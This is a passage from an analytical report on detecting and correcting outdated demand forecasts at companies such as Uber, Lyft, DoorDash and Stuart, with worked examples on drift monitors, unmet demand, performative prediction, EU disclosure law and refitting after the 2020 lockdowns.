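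Uber later tested Prophet on three sets of payment data for another monitoring program, uVitals. Uber's *uVitals* (2023) reports that Prophet found 67% and 94% of the known anomalies in the two seasonal sets but only 33% in the set without a seasonal pattern, where it sometimes fitted a pattern that did not exist. Another method, STL, found 67% in that set. The sets may have contained few anomalies, since several results are simple fractions such as one third and two thirds.

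After D3's release, Uber reported an average detection time of two days. It was monitoring more than 300 important data sets and had found more than six problems in its marketplace and fare data. Because the job runs once a day, two days is close to the fastest possible result. But the average is based on few incidents and cannot include any that D3 missed. Uber also reports a more than 20-fold improvement, which is about the 45 days of the fare incident divided by two. If Uber calculated it that way, the figure compares one bad case with an average.

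### Small parts of a large total

D3 also calculates its statistics separately for each city and for each combination of app version and operating system. Uber's reason was that faults often start in one city or with a new app version and may not show up in the overall figures.

When one part of a total changes, the percentage change in the total equals that part's share times its percentage change. If a city with 2% of trips loses half of them, the total falls by 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3% for the daily total and 8% for the city. The loss is then a third of a standard deviation in the total, and the CUSUM test with a limit of 5 would take 86 days on average to raise an alarm. In the city's own data, the loss is more than six standard deviations, and the test would raise an alarm on the first day. Totals can also hide opposite movements, as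 when Uber's rides collapsed and its deliveries doubled.

Dividing the data further eventually stops helping. In a zone that averages four requests an hour, chance alone gives a standard deviation of two requests, so losing half the demand is a drop of only one standard deviation. Uber warns that smaller samples make false alerts more likely. It estimates that covering the whole company would require monitoring more than 100,000 statistics. If each produced a false alert once in 1,000 days, staff would receive about 100 false alerts a day.

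### What D3 could reveal about a change in behaviour

Uber built D3 to find faulty data, but it only compares statistics with their past values, so it would also flag some real changes in behaviour. Which changes it flags depends on the statistics it tracks. If trips fell by 80% and the remaining trips were like the old ones, a count of distinct trips or riders would fall sharply, but the median fare and the percentage of missing values would stay the same.

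A change in the mix of trips would affect the medians and percentages, but D3 could not identify the cause. In a lockdown, for example, surge charges would probably become rare because few people order cars. The share of sessions with a surge charge would then fall much as it would if the app had stopped recording the charge. An engineer could tell the two apart by checking trip counts or recent changes to the app. The company should repair the data after a recording fault, but if behaviour has changed, the data are correct and the model is out of date.

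D3's alert handling suits temporary faults better than lasting changes. Staff can mark an alert as true or false, and D3 leaves the days with true alerts out of its later predictions. That makes sense for corrupted data, but after a lockdown it would keep the expected range at the old level, and the alerts would continue every day. If nobody marked the alerts as true, the new days would enter the history and the range would gradually move to the new level. The alerts would then stop, but a demand model trained before the lockdown might still be wrong.

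A separate job switches off alerts for statistics that Prophet predicts badly, to reduce noise. Prophet would also predict badly after a sudden change in behaviour. Uber doesn't say over what period the job measures the errors, so it is unclear whether such a change could switch off the alerts it should trigger.

In February 2023, Uber was still only planning to use D3 to compare its models' training data with the data they received in use. D3's reported results therefore concern data quality and don't show how quickly Uber would notice an outdated demand model. Airbnb's monitoring of lead times comes closer to detecting that kind of failure because it tracks guest behavior.

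### False alarms and delay

An operator can make the CUSUM test more or less sensitive by changing the limit h. The table applies to independent, normally distributed errors, with σ = 10 and k = 0.5. Real forecast errors are usually correlated, which makes false alarms more frequent.

| Limit h | Average checks between false alarms | Checks to detect a miss of 5 | A miss of 10 | A miss of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
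| 4 | 340 | 27 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 930 | 38 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 84 | 16 | 4 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 8 makes false alarms 20 times rarer. A company that checks 2,000 cities daily would get about one false alarm every ten days instead of about two a day. The higher limit delays the detection of a large break by only about one check, but it more than doubles the time needed to detect a small bias.

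Uber met this problem when it used uVitals to monitor gross bookings in 2,000 cities. In the first ten days, uVitals raised 232 alerts, of which Uber judged only 11 to be genuine. If uVitals checked each city daily, an average city produced a false alert only once in 90 days, but all the cities together produced 22 a day. Most came from cities with little traffic, so Uber filtered those cities out, which left the 11 alerts it had judged genuine. However, Uber acknowledged that the other alerts looked legitimate and said it rejected them because the business could not act on them. With the filter, a real change in a small city would go unnoticed for longer. Uber also reported the filter's success on the same ten days of data that had prompted it to add the filter.

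Sample size matters as much as the choice of test. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. The population stability index, a measure popular in banking, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The index divides values into ten ranges and adds up the differences between the old and new shares of records in each. With 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, close to the usual alarm level of 0.2.

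Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many, substantially reduced false alarms for the other methods. But his detailed tables show the same counts with and without the correction. The counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are also surprisingly low, at less than one day in 30. Without a correction, fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one alarm on about half of all days. The software may have applied a correction by default.

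*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) explains that an operator can cap the probability of any false alarm before a chosen date, or over the whole life of the monitor, instead of setting a limit on the average time between false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level has an average of 20 days between false alarms and a 79% chance of at least one in a month. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), written with patient monitoring in mind, caps the probability of a false alarm within a moving window. A company could use this to limit how often its engineers are called out in any given week.

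How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does about them. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, gives a rule for deciding whether to replace the form of a model, for example by adding a seasonal pattern. The company should act if

q · K · c > R

where q is the probability that the current form is wrong enough to matter, K is the number of future periods affected, c is the avoidable loss in each, and R is the cost of the change. Suppose that a change costs $20,000, that wrong forecasts cost $5,000 a week, and that the next scheduled review is 12 weeks away. The company should act if q is above one third. If the forecasts are so far off that they cost $50,000 a week, it should act if q is above one in thirty.

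Overreacting can also make forecasts worse. When Katz tested automatic triggers on 47,982 monthly series, the most sensitive ones made forecasts up to 3.4% less accurate than choosing the model's form again every month. A trigger based on the model's recent errors did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of changes. The form of the model made little difference to accuracy in these series, so the test is weak evidence about how triggers would perform in a break as large as the one in March 2020, when c was far higher and the first day's errors would have exceeded almost any limit.

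## Why is the failure harder to see from outside the company?

Uber's engineers can compare a model's forecast for a given day with the requests that came in. People outside the company see only the trips, fares and waits after the company has acted on the forecast. Those actions can change the outcomes enough to hide the error.

To measure the error independently, an outsider would need four kinds of record:

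- The forecasts, each with the time at which the model made it. Running today's model on an old date doesn't recover them, because today's model may have learned from what happened next.
- The inputs as they stood at that time, which help to separate a faulty data feed from a change in behaviour.
- The outcomes, including requests that no driver served.
- The version of the model behind each forecast. Uber retrains its travel-time network weekly, so its forecasts from March and April come from different versions.

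| Group | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | Fares and waits on their own trips | Other people's requests, most drivers |
| Drivers | Their own offers, pay and idle time | Total requests and drivers in the area |
| Investors | Quarterly bookings, trips and users; management's guidance | Results and forecasts by zone and hour |
| Regulators | Trip records, where the law requires them | Unserved requests, forecasts |
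| Researchers | Public trip records, fares they collect themselves | Unserved requests, forecasts |

Riders and drivers can check the few forecasts that Uber shows them. A driver who joins an airport queue after seeing a "short" expected wait soon knows whether the forecast was right. But one wait is little evidence of a model's accuracy, and most drivers can't compare their waits with everyone else's.

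### Completed trips and unmet demand

Suppose D riders request a car in one zone during one hour, and S drivers are there, each with time for one trip. The number of completed trips is

T = min(D, S)

Suppose the company sends one driver for each request it forecasts. The small model forecast 58 requests for the Friday after a count of 30, so the company sends 58 drivers.

| Requests | Completed trips | Unserved riders | Idle drivers | True error | Error in trip records |
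|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 58 | 32 | 0 | +32 | 0 |
| 58 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 28 | −28 | −28 |

With 90 requests, the forecast looks exact. If a researcher obtained the stored forecasts but could compare them only with completed trips, every error would be zero or negative. Over the two hours with 90 and 30 requests, the true errors average +2 and the recorded ones −14, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates demand. Without the stored forecasts, even the third row looks normal, because a driver with no passenger leaves no trip record.

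Unmet demand can also corrupt the next forecast. Suppose a company starts with 80 drivers and forecasts by repeating last week's completed trips. If requests over four weeks are 90, 70, 95 and 85, completed trips are 80, 70, 70 and 70. The forecast can fall but never rise, because trips can't exceed the number of drivers sent. Repeating last week's value recovered best from a lockdown when the counts included all demand, but with counts of completed trips it would hold supply at its lowest level while riders came back. A company can avoid this by forecasting requests, or by sending more drivers than it expects to need.

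The operator can do that because it sees more of the demand. In the hour with 58 trips, it might record 140 app openings and 90 requests. (These numbers are invented.) Even 90 may understate demand, because some people see a long wait and close the app without requesting a ride. The 140 openings may overstate it, because they include people who were only comparing prices and repeat openings by the same person. Neither number includes people who have given up on the app. The operator therefore has to estimate unmet demand too, but it starts from much better data than an outsider who knows only that there were 58 trips.

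A company can also stop offering a service. According to *Were ride-hailing fares affected by the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Silveira-Santos, Rodríguez González and colleagues, 2022), Uber and Lyft suspended pooled rides in early March 2020, and the number of pooled trips dropped sharply as a result. Trip counts after that date don't measure how many people still wanted to share a car.

### How fares and bonuses absorb an error

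The example so far keeps the fare fixed. Surge pricing changes it within minutes, and this alters both sides of the formula. Suppose that multiplying the normal fare by p reduces requests from 90 to 90/p and raises the number of drivers from 58 to 58p. Requests and drivers match when

90/p = 58p, so p = √(90/58) ≈ 1.25

When the fare rises by a quarter, about 72 people request a car and all of them get one. The forecast of 58 then seems too low by 14. At the normal fare, 90 people would have requested a car, and the forecast would have been too low by 32. The company's own count also includes only the 72 requests, so its analysts have to estimate how many people the higher fare put off to recover the figure of 90.

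The company could instead pay drivers bonuses. If bonuses of $5 each bring in 32 more drivers, all 90 riders travel at the normal fare, and the trip records look as they would after a perfect forecast. The bonuses cost $160, or 12% of bookings at $15 a trip. An investor would see that cost only as part of a quarterly total for the whole company.

When the forecast is too high, drivers bear much of the cost. With 30 requests, 58 drivers and an unchanged fare, the average driver completes about half a trip in the hour and earns 48% less than with a full hour's work. If the forecast is too low and the company doesn't adjust fares or bonuses, riders wait until drivers finish other trips.

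All of these signs have other possible causes. Fares can rise after a concert, a road closure or a change in the company's pricing rules. Waits lengthen in heavy traffic and when drivers turn down more offers. Hourly earnings fall if more people sign up to drive or the company takes a larger share. The forecast may even have been right. Suppose the company correctly expected 90 requests but only 58 drivers chose to work. Fares, waits and trips could then be the same as if it had forecast only 58 requests, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart.

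### Lyft fares in Atlanta and Boston

Researchers can collect fares without the company's help if its systems let outside software request them. Silveira-Santos and colleagues did this through Lyft's programming interface. Every hour in 2019 and 2020, they requested the fare for the same 110 routes in Atlanta and 90 in Boston, collecting almost 3.5 million fares. Because the routes stayed the same, a change in average fare can't come from a change in where people travelled. They could not get the same information from the interfaces of other companies in the two cities.

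The average fare rose 17% in Atlanta, from $16.97 to $19.85, and 2% in Boston, from $18.71 to $19.01. Average fares rose in 2020 while demand for rides collapsed, which is strong evidence against Silveira-Santos and colleagues' suggestion that fares can be a reasonable stand-in for demand where official data are missing. The slow return of American drivers could explain the increase in fares.

The researchers also fitted Prophet, the forecasting program that Uber's drift monitor uses, to the 2019 fares. In a test on the last months of 2019, its average error was 6.6% in Atlanta and 8.8% in Boston. From mid-March 2020, fares were mostly lower than it predicted, and Silveira-Santos and colleagues conclude that the pandemic affected them. But fares in this period were higher on average than in 2019, so Prophet had apparently projected a substantial rise. With no more than a year of data, it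 could not separate a lasting trend from a seasonal one, so part of the gap may come from a poor projection rather than the pandemic.

Atlanta's fares peaked in June and July 2020, well above the prediction. Silveira-Santos and colleagues point to protests against police killings, which blocked several roads, including an interstate highway through the centre. Too few drivers, or a forecast at Lyft that underestimated the recovery, would also raise fares. The data contain the fare, distance, duration and time of each query, but not how many drivers were available or how many people wanted a ride, so they aren't enough to identify the cause.

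A second model predicted fares one hour ahead from the previous three hours. Its error in Boston fell from 5.9% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2020, while in Atlanta it rose from 1.6% to 4.0%. The researchers trained a separate model for each year, so these numbers don't show how a model trained before the pandemic would have performed during it. They attribute the errors mainly to sudden surges, which were common in Boston in 2019 and mattered less in 2020. An outsider's fare model can therefore become more accurate during a disruption, regardless of how the company's own forecasts perform.

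### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also influence the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. It gives the example of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that traffic predictions can be self-negating, because drivers avoid the roads where they expect a jam.

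A ride-hailing company's forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. If the company expects a busy evening and sends more drivers, waits are shorter and more people may order a car, which helps make the forecast come true. If it tells drivers where it expects a shortage, enough of them may go there to prevent it, making the forecast wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the numbers in a fitted model and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that using the model produces. A model is "performatively stable" if it has the smallest average error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model.

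To see how retraining can reach such a point, suppose a zone would be 40 drivers short without a forecast. When the company forecasts a shortage of g drivers, b · g drivers move there, so the actual shortage is 40 − b · g. Each week, the company forecasts the previous week's actual shortage.

| Drivers who respond per driver forecast missing (b) | Forecasts in successive weeks | Result |
|---|---|---|
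| 0.5 | 40, 20, 30, 25, 27.5 | Settles at 26.7 |
| 1 | 40, 0, 40, 0, 40 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 70, −65, 137.5 | Swings grow |

(A negative number is a surplus of drivers.) Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise it can fail to converge. Training on the average of all past outcomes fixes the problem in the second row, giving forecasts of 40, 0, 20 and 20. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a general result, with no assumption about how the data respond, for a related procedure that retrains and then chooses at random among the models so far. After a lockdown, however, averaging over all past data keeps the old level of demand in the forecast.

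Someone who saw only the weekly shortages would probably call the swings distribution shift, although the riders and the way drivers responded had not changed. Perdomo and colleagues observe that companies routinely treat such swings as a nuisance and retrain. Their theory does not cover the lockdown itself, because it assumes that using the same model at different times produces the same distribution, and a stay-at-home order changes the distribution whatever model is in use.

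The theory also shows why an accurate forecast can be a bad one. If riders make 90 requests and the company sends one driver for each request it forecasts, completed trips will equal any forecast from 0 to 90. All of these forecasts are stable, with a recorded error of zero. A company that forecast 10 requests and sent 10 drivers would seem to have forecast perfectly while leaving 80 riders without a car. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves in a more general setting that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but often undesirable.

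Measuring how a forecast affects the outcome it predicts requires the forecasts themselves. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as a cause of the outcome, alongside the model's inputs. Since the model calculates the prediction from those inputs, an analyst can separate the prediction's effect from theirs only if similar inputs have led to different predictions, for example before and after a change of model. This is another reason to keep a record of model versions.

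*Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to forecasts over time, where people respond after a delay. When forecasts of COVID-19 deaths are high, governments tighten restrictions, people move around less, and deaths later fall. The method finds the delay at which an input, such as people's movement, best lines up with the outcome. It then forecasts the input over that delay and uses the result to forecast the outcome.

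In tests with five types of neural network, the method had a lower average error than ordinary training, by 37% for weekly COVID-19 deaths and 13% for traffic in Los Angeles. But the inputs were records of movement and traffic at neighbouring sensors, not forecasts that officials or drivers had seen. Traffic at one sensor helps predict traffic at the next even if nobody reads a forecast. The results therefore support modelling delays, but they don't establish that forecasts caused the changes.

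### What European law makes companies disclose

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives people who work through apps rights to information about the software that manages them. Most of these rights also apply to the self-employed. The directive covers automated systems that make or support decisions about workers' access to work and their earnings, including the pricing of individual jobs. A demand forecast used in surge pricing probably counts as part of such a system, although the directive doesn't mention forecasts.

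| Record an outsider needs | What the Directive requires |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | No routine disclosure; a court or authority can order a company to hand over relevant evidence during a case |
| Inputs | Categories of data and main parameters, with their relative importance; each worker's own data |
| Outcomes | Average hours and income, on request; nothing on unserved requests |
| Model versions | Notice before changes that affect working conditions; no history of versions |

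People outside the company could not tell from a list of parameters that a model was outdated. A company might tell drivers that fares depend mostly on current requests, then on nearby drivers, then on forecast demand. That description would still be accurate in the week after a stay-at-home order, because the model would use the same inputs with the same weights.

At least every two years, companies must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and give the results to workers' representatives. An evaluation could reveal a lasting fall in earnings but miss shorter ones, since a city could go through several lockdowns and reopenings in the two years from March 2020. The averages for hours and income cover a whole country, so they wouldn't show errors in individual zones. Courts can order companies to disclose confidential evidence, which might include old forecasts, but the Directive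 doesn't require companies to keep them.

The most useful provision for researchers may be drivers' right to have their work data sent directly to someone else, such as a union or university. If 200 of a city's 5,000 drivers did this, and they were a random sample, researchers could estimate the share of drivers idle at a given moment to within about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence, assuming drivers are idle about half the time. That is precise enough to detect a large change across the city. But in a zone with 58 drivers, only two or three would be in the sample. Drivers who volunteer their data may also not be typical. EU data protection law already gave drivers a narrower right to their data, but a limited search found no study that used driver data from legal requests to measure a forecasting error.

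Few countries had these rules in force on time. The Directive requires governments to pass national laws by 2 December 2026, and the companies' duties depend on those laws. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed them and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds Lithuania to the countries that met the deadline.

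Estonia chose a minimal version. *Платформы довольны* (dv.ee, 2026) describes the bill as it stood in July. It would have required companies to explain how algorithms affect pay and job allocation, and to report regularly to the labour inspectorate how many workers they had, their contracts and their hours. Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, welcomed the bill, mainly because its drivers would remain independent contractors.

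### Judging by waits and earnings

A regulator may not need to see the model, because a driver who spends half the evening without a passenger loses the same income whether the cause is a bad forecast, too many drivers or a deliberate policy of keeping cars close to customers. Unpaid waiting and low pay have both been documented without a company's forecasts. Workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Human Rights Watch also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

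Rules about outcomes can also give the company a reason to correct its forecasts. If the law required it to pay drivers $20 for each hour they wait, the 28 idle drivers in the example would cost it $560 an hour. Its engineers have the records to find out why the drivers are waiting, and the regulator wouldn't have to understand the model. This is a good reason to regulate waits and pay directly, especially since a company can describe its model accurately and still underpay people.

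Such outcomes are much weaker evidence about forecasting. In the example, 28 of 58 drivers (48%) are idle. That is within the range that workers described to Human Rights Watch without any sudden change in demand, so a high idle share alone is not a sign that a model has become outdated.

More detailed outcome data could narrow down the cause. Suppose two neighbouring zones each have 58 drivers, and one has 90 requests while the other has 30. The totals of 116 drivers and 120 requests nearly match, yet 32 riders have no car and 28 drivers have no passenger. A general shortage of drivers can't explain both. The company may have misjudged where demand would be, or drivers may have refused to move. A regulator could use data on waits, unserved requests and idle time for each zone and hour to find such cases, and then ask for the forecasts from those hours.

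## How should a model be refitted after a break?

Once a company knows its model is out of date, it can refit the model on data from after the break. In the first weeks it has little of that data, so its estimates are noisy. Adding older data reduces the noise but pulls the estimates toward conditions that no longer exist.

### How much old data to keep

The simplest case is a single number, such as the new average for Friday at 6 p.m. Suppose there are n counts from after the break and m from before it. The old and new averages differ by d, and single counts vary around their average with a standard deviation of s. If an analyst averages all the counts, the expected squared error of the estimate is

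(m · d/(m + n))² + s²/(m + n)

The first term is the squared bias that the old counts introduce, and the second is the variance. With the new counts alone, the bias is zero and the variance is s²/n. The table shows the result for s = 10 and four counts from each period.

| Size of the break (d) | New counts only | All eight counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 requests | 25 | 6.25 + 12.5 = 18.75 |
| 70 requests | 25 | 1,225 + 12.5 = 1,237.5 |

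The old counts help when d² is smaller than s² · (1/m + 1/n), which here means a break of less than about 7 requests. With a year of weekly counts from each period, the limit falls to about 2 requests, because the new data are then precise enough on their own.

Keeping old data can raise the error much more than it can lower it. The error in a forecast for a single Friday also includes that Friday's own noise, which adds 100 to every figure in the table. Keeping the old counts lowers the typical forecast error from 11.2 to 10.9 requests after the small break, but raises it to 36.6 after the large one.

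Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied the same trade-off for regression models. They proved that, when the inputs are unrelated to the errors, a forecaster should keep more old data if the break is small, there is little new data, or the data have become noisier since the break. After a very large break, the forecaster should use only the new data.

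To apply this rule exactly, a forecaster needs the date and size of the break, which are hard to estimate. In one set of simulations with 100 observations, a small break came after the 25th, but the statistical test placed it at the 16th on average. A method that used such estimates to calculate the best mix of old and new data generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break. For small breaks, averaging the forecasts from many training windows, without dating the break, often worked better.

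A lockdown is easier to handle in one way, because its date is public. But Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations kept the long-run average constant and changed only the relations between variables or the amount of noise, so they did not include location shifts like the one in March 2020. Their theory also assumes that no further break occurs before the date of the forecast, which was not true for cities that reopened and closed again in 2020.

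A break may change some numbers in a demand model much more than others. Four weeks of data include only four observations for each of the small model's 168 hourly values, and perhaps no heavy rain. An analyst could re-estimate the hourly values from those four weeks and keep the old estimate of the effect of rain, but only if that effect is still the same. If each millimetre of rain still raises demand by 5%, it adds 5 requests when the usual number is 100 but only 1.5 when it is 30, so the analyst could keep the old percentage but not the old number of added requests.

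### Four weeks at Google Maps and a year at DoorDash

In September 2020, Google and DoorDash described opposite choices of training data. After worldwide traffic fell by up to half at the start of lockdowns, Google changed its traffic models to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over older ones (Lau, 2020, *Google Maps 101*). DoorDash extended its training data from eight weeks to a year, and Cai reports that this significantly improved its demand forecasts.

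Google said that its predicted arrival times had been accurate for over 97% of trips, but it did not define "accurate" or give separate figures for the models before and after the update.

Cai's team also tried to make the training data more like current conditions. In one test they used fewer examples from before the pandemic, and in another, fewer from its volatile first months. Each change either made little difference or made the forecasts worse. Leaving out holidays had almost no effect, probably because the lag features still carried holiday demand into the inputs for later days.

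In DoorDash's three-week test, the retrained model's score was in range 95% of the time and the old model's 67%. If DoorDash scored each day once, as its description suggests, those figures mean 20 and 14 days out of 21, a difference of six days. DoorDash also used an unusual score, the share of orders that came from regions and half-hours for which the model had predicted too much. This measures the balance between predictions that are too high and too low, but not the size of the errors, so a model could stay in range while being far too high in some regions and far too low in others.

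DoorDash changed several other things at the same time. It had aimed the old model at the top of the target range, and staff then adjusted it to lower its predictions. It aimed the new model at the middle, which could have kept more days in range even without new data. The team also changed the number of trees and added inputs for the day of the week and the time to the nearest meal. Cai gives no separate figure for the effect of the longer history.

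The two choices are compatible because the models use old data differently. Google combines live traffic with the usual speed on each road to predict conditions up to about an hour ahead, so outdated usual speeds would distort its predictions directly. Drivers also cover over a billion kilometres a day with the app, so two weeks give a large sample for any busy road. DoorDash's model gets the current level of demand from its lag features. It uses the training data to learn how demand at a given hour relates to demand on earlier days, and some of those relations may have survived the break. Unlike eight weeks of data, a year also covers every season.

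### Combining old and new forecasts in 294 areas

A company can combine forecasts from more than one training window. In *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms*, Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2023) did this with two windows for Stuart, a delivery company, using data on hourly parcel deliveries in 294 areas of the United Kingdom from January 2019 to March 2021.

Each night, their program uses a regression for each area to forecast every hour of the next seven days. It also checks whether the daily forecast errors have changed suddenly. When it finds such a break, it fits the regression twice, once on the full history and once on the data since the break, and averages the two forecasts with equal weight. If there is too little data since the break to fit the second regression, it uses the full-history forecast alone.

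Hu and colleagues compared this method with three others by the symmetric percentage error of their next-day forecasts. The table shows how much larger the other methods' errors were. The neural network was an LSTM, which they retrained monthly.

| Method | February 2019 to March 2020 | April 2020 to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same hour last week | 25.2% larger | 20.3% larger |
| Prophet | 3.7% larger | 15.5% larger |
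| Neural network | 11.4% larger | 21.1% larger |

The combined method performed best in both periods. But the other methods are different kinds of model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the treatment of breaks. Copying last week's value was the only method that narrowed its performance gap with the combined method after March 2020. This is expected after a break, because copying last week's value doesn't rely on an average of old data.

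Stuart, which had been using Prophet, estimated that each delivery it failed to plan for cost £1.14 and each planned delivery that didn't happen cost £0.54. At these costs, the new method would save about £3.1 million a year compared with Prophet. The savings estimate relies on the first three months of 2021, when demand was much higher than before the pandemic, and on Stuart's own costs.

An equal-weight average removes only part of the error after a large location shift. In the Friday example, the old model forecasts 58 requests and a model fitted to the new data forecasts 30. Their average, 44, is still 14 too high. In the first weeks, when the method has to use the full history alone, it would forecast 58.

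The first data after a break can also be misleading. Stuart's demand fell sharply for several weeks in spring 2020, then grew rapidly, in most areas to several times its old level. A model fitted only to those first weeks would have learned a level that was soon far too low. A retrospective test found an average of about eleven breaks per area across the whole period, with 181 of them on 22 and 23 March 2020 alone.

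Another option is to let an algorithm choose which parts of the past to use. In *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift*, Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the full history, then retrained part of it on whichever past periods gave the best forecasts for the most recent data. This reduced the error by 8.4% on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of five data sets. However, retraining the same part on evenly sampled history reduced the error by 6.7%, so most of the gain came from retraining rather than from the choice of periods. For taxi trips, even sampling gave better forecasts than choosing past periods.

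### How often to refit

More frequent refitting does not by itself make forecasts more accurate. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models on two large retail sales datasets, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Retraining less often kept the forecasts about as accurate and reduced computing costs. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds that less frequent retraining can cut these costs by up to 75% and also makes forecasts more stable from one update to the next.

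These results are good evidence against retraining every day out of habit, but we can learn little from them about the weeks after a break. One of Zanotti's data sets ends in 2016, and the other starts in 2020, so neither covers more than a few weeks of the transition into the pandemic. A company could reasonably retrain infrequently in ordinary times and refit immediately when its forecast errors jump.

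### Forecasting changes instead of levels

A differenced model forecasts how much demand will change and adds this to a recent value, so it needs no estimate of the long-run average. A differenced version of the small model is

ŷ(t) = y(t − 168) + b · (r(t) − r(t − 168))

This model takes the count from the same hour last week and corrects it for the difference in rain. It also updates the whole weekly pattern within a week. When the busiest hour in Chicago moved from 6 p.m. to 3 p.m., it would have moved its peak to 3 p.m. a week later. It still estimates the effect of rain from old data.

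As with the seasonal naive forecast, the drawback is extra noise. Averaging several recent weeks reduces the noise but keeps the old level in the forecast for longer. The table shows this for dry Fridays whose counts vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10. The last three columns show forecasts, without the noise, when requests fall from 100 to 30 in the first week of a stay-at-home order and stay there.

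| Weeks averaged | Typical error in stable times | Forecast for week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 100 | 82.5 | 47.5 |
| 52 | 10.1 | 100 | 98.7 | 96.0 |

If the counts are independent, copying last week's count therefore makes the typical error 40% larger than averaging a year of counts does. The increase is smaller if a busy Friday tends to follow another busy Friday, as in the small model. All three windows forecast 100 for the first week.

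Neural networks can use a similar method, subtracting the average of the recent inputs before forecasting and adding it back afterwards. This assumes that the next period will have the same level as the last. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dish-TS*, tried to relax this assumption by training one small network to estimate the level of the inputs and another to estimate the level of the period ahead. They report that this improved existing forecasting models by more than 20% on average. But the second network estimates the future level from the same past values, so on the first Friday of a lockdown, when those values were still normal, it would predict a normal level.

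### Updating after every outcome

Online updating adjusts a model after each new outcome instead of refitting it from scratch. For a single average, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + g · (outcome − old estimate)

If g is one divided by the number of outcomes so far, the estimate is their ordinary average. After 100 Fridays averaging 100, a count of 30 lowers the estimate only to 99.3. Hu and colleagues use a regression version of this rule because it saves computing time, but they warn that it works well only while the model's parameters are stable. A model updated this way every night can therefore still adapt very slowly.

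If g stays at 0.3, older counts lose 30% of their weight each week. The estimate falls to 79 after the first low count, then to 64, 54 and 47. A higher g makes the estimate adapt faster but also react more to random variation in the counts.

A forecast for several steps ahead can't be fully checked until the last step has passed, which takes 24 hours for a 24-hour forecast. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) found that many tests of online methods ignore this delay and give the model the full outcome after a single step, before most of it has happened. This inflated the apparent gain of simple methods by up to 110%. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also recommends learning only from fully observed outcomes.

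According to Fentazi and colleagues, tests that follow the original FSNet study make this mistake at every step. FSNet is the network that kept errors small during Melbourne's lockdowns. If the Melbourne test forecast several hours ahead and used outcomes before they would have been known, it overstated the benefit of updating.

Fentazi and colleagues repeated the tests with realistic delays for four recent methods, each of which leaves the main neural network fixed and adjusts a small addition to it. They used the original code on five data sets, two on electricity transformers and one each on weather, electricity use and road traffic. All four methods improved the forecasts on one of the transformer sets. On the other four data sets, the largest statistically significant improvement over the fixed network was half a percent, and at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse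 on each set. With longer delays, every method that had a detectable effect on the second transformer set became harmful.

The researchers also built a simpler method from six copies of a standard correction formula, each of which discounts old data at a different rate. With hourly data, the fastest has a memory of about four days, and the slowest doesn't discount old data at all. The method's forecast is the median of the six corrected forecasts and the original one. Using whichever copy had recently been most accurate worked badly on some data, because outcomes arrived late and the method could keep using a copy for up to 24 steps after it began to fail.

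On the electricity data, the simpler online updating method reduced a fixed linear model's average squared error from 86.1 to 6.0. Copying the value from 24 hours earlier gave an error of 6.5, so most of the improvement didn't require any learning. Because these averages cover about 12,000 to 49,000 steps, they don't show how the methods perform in the first days after a sudden break.

Another way to adapt is to use similar situations from the past. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, adjust the last layer of a neural network before each forecast, using earlier cases from a similar stage of the daily or seasonal cycle. The average improvement was 8.7% to 15.1% where their test had found that the model's errors depended strongly on such conditions, and 0.3% to 6.3% elsewhere. Their test does not evaluate unobserved influences, which they say include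 sudden policy changes. A first lockdown would also have no similar earlier cases.

### Correcting the prediction intervals

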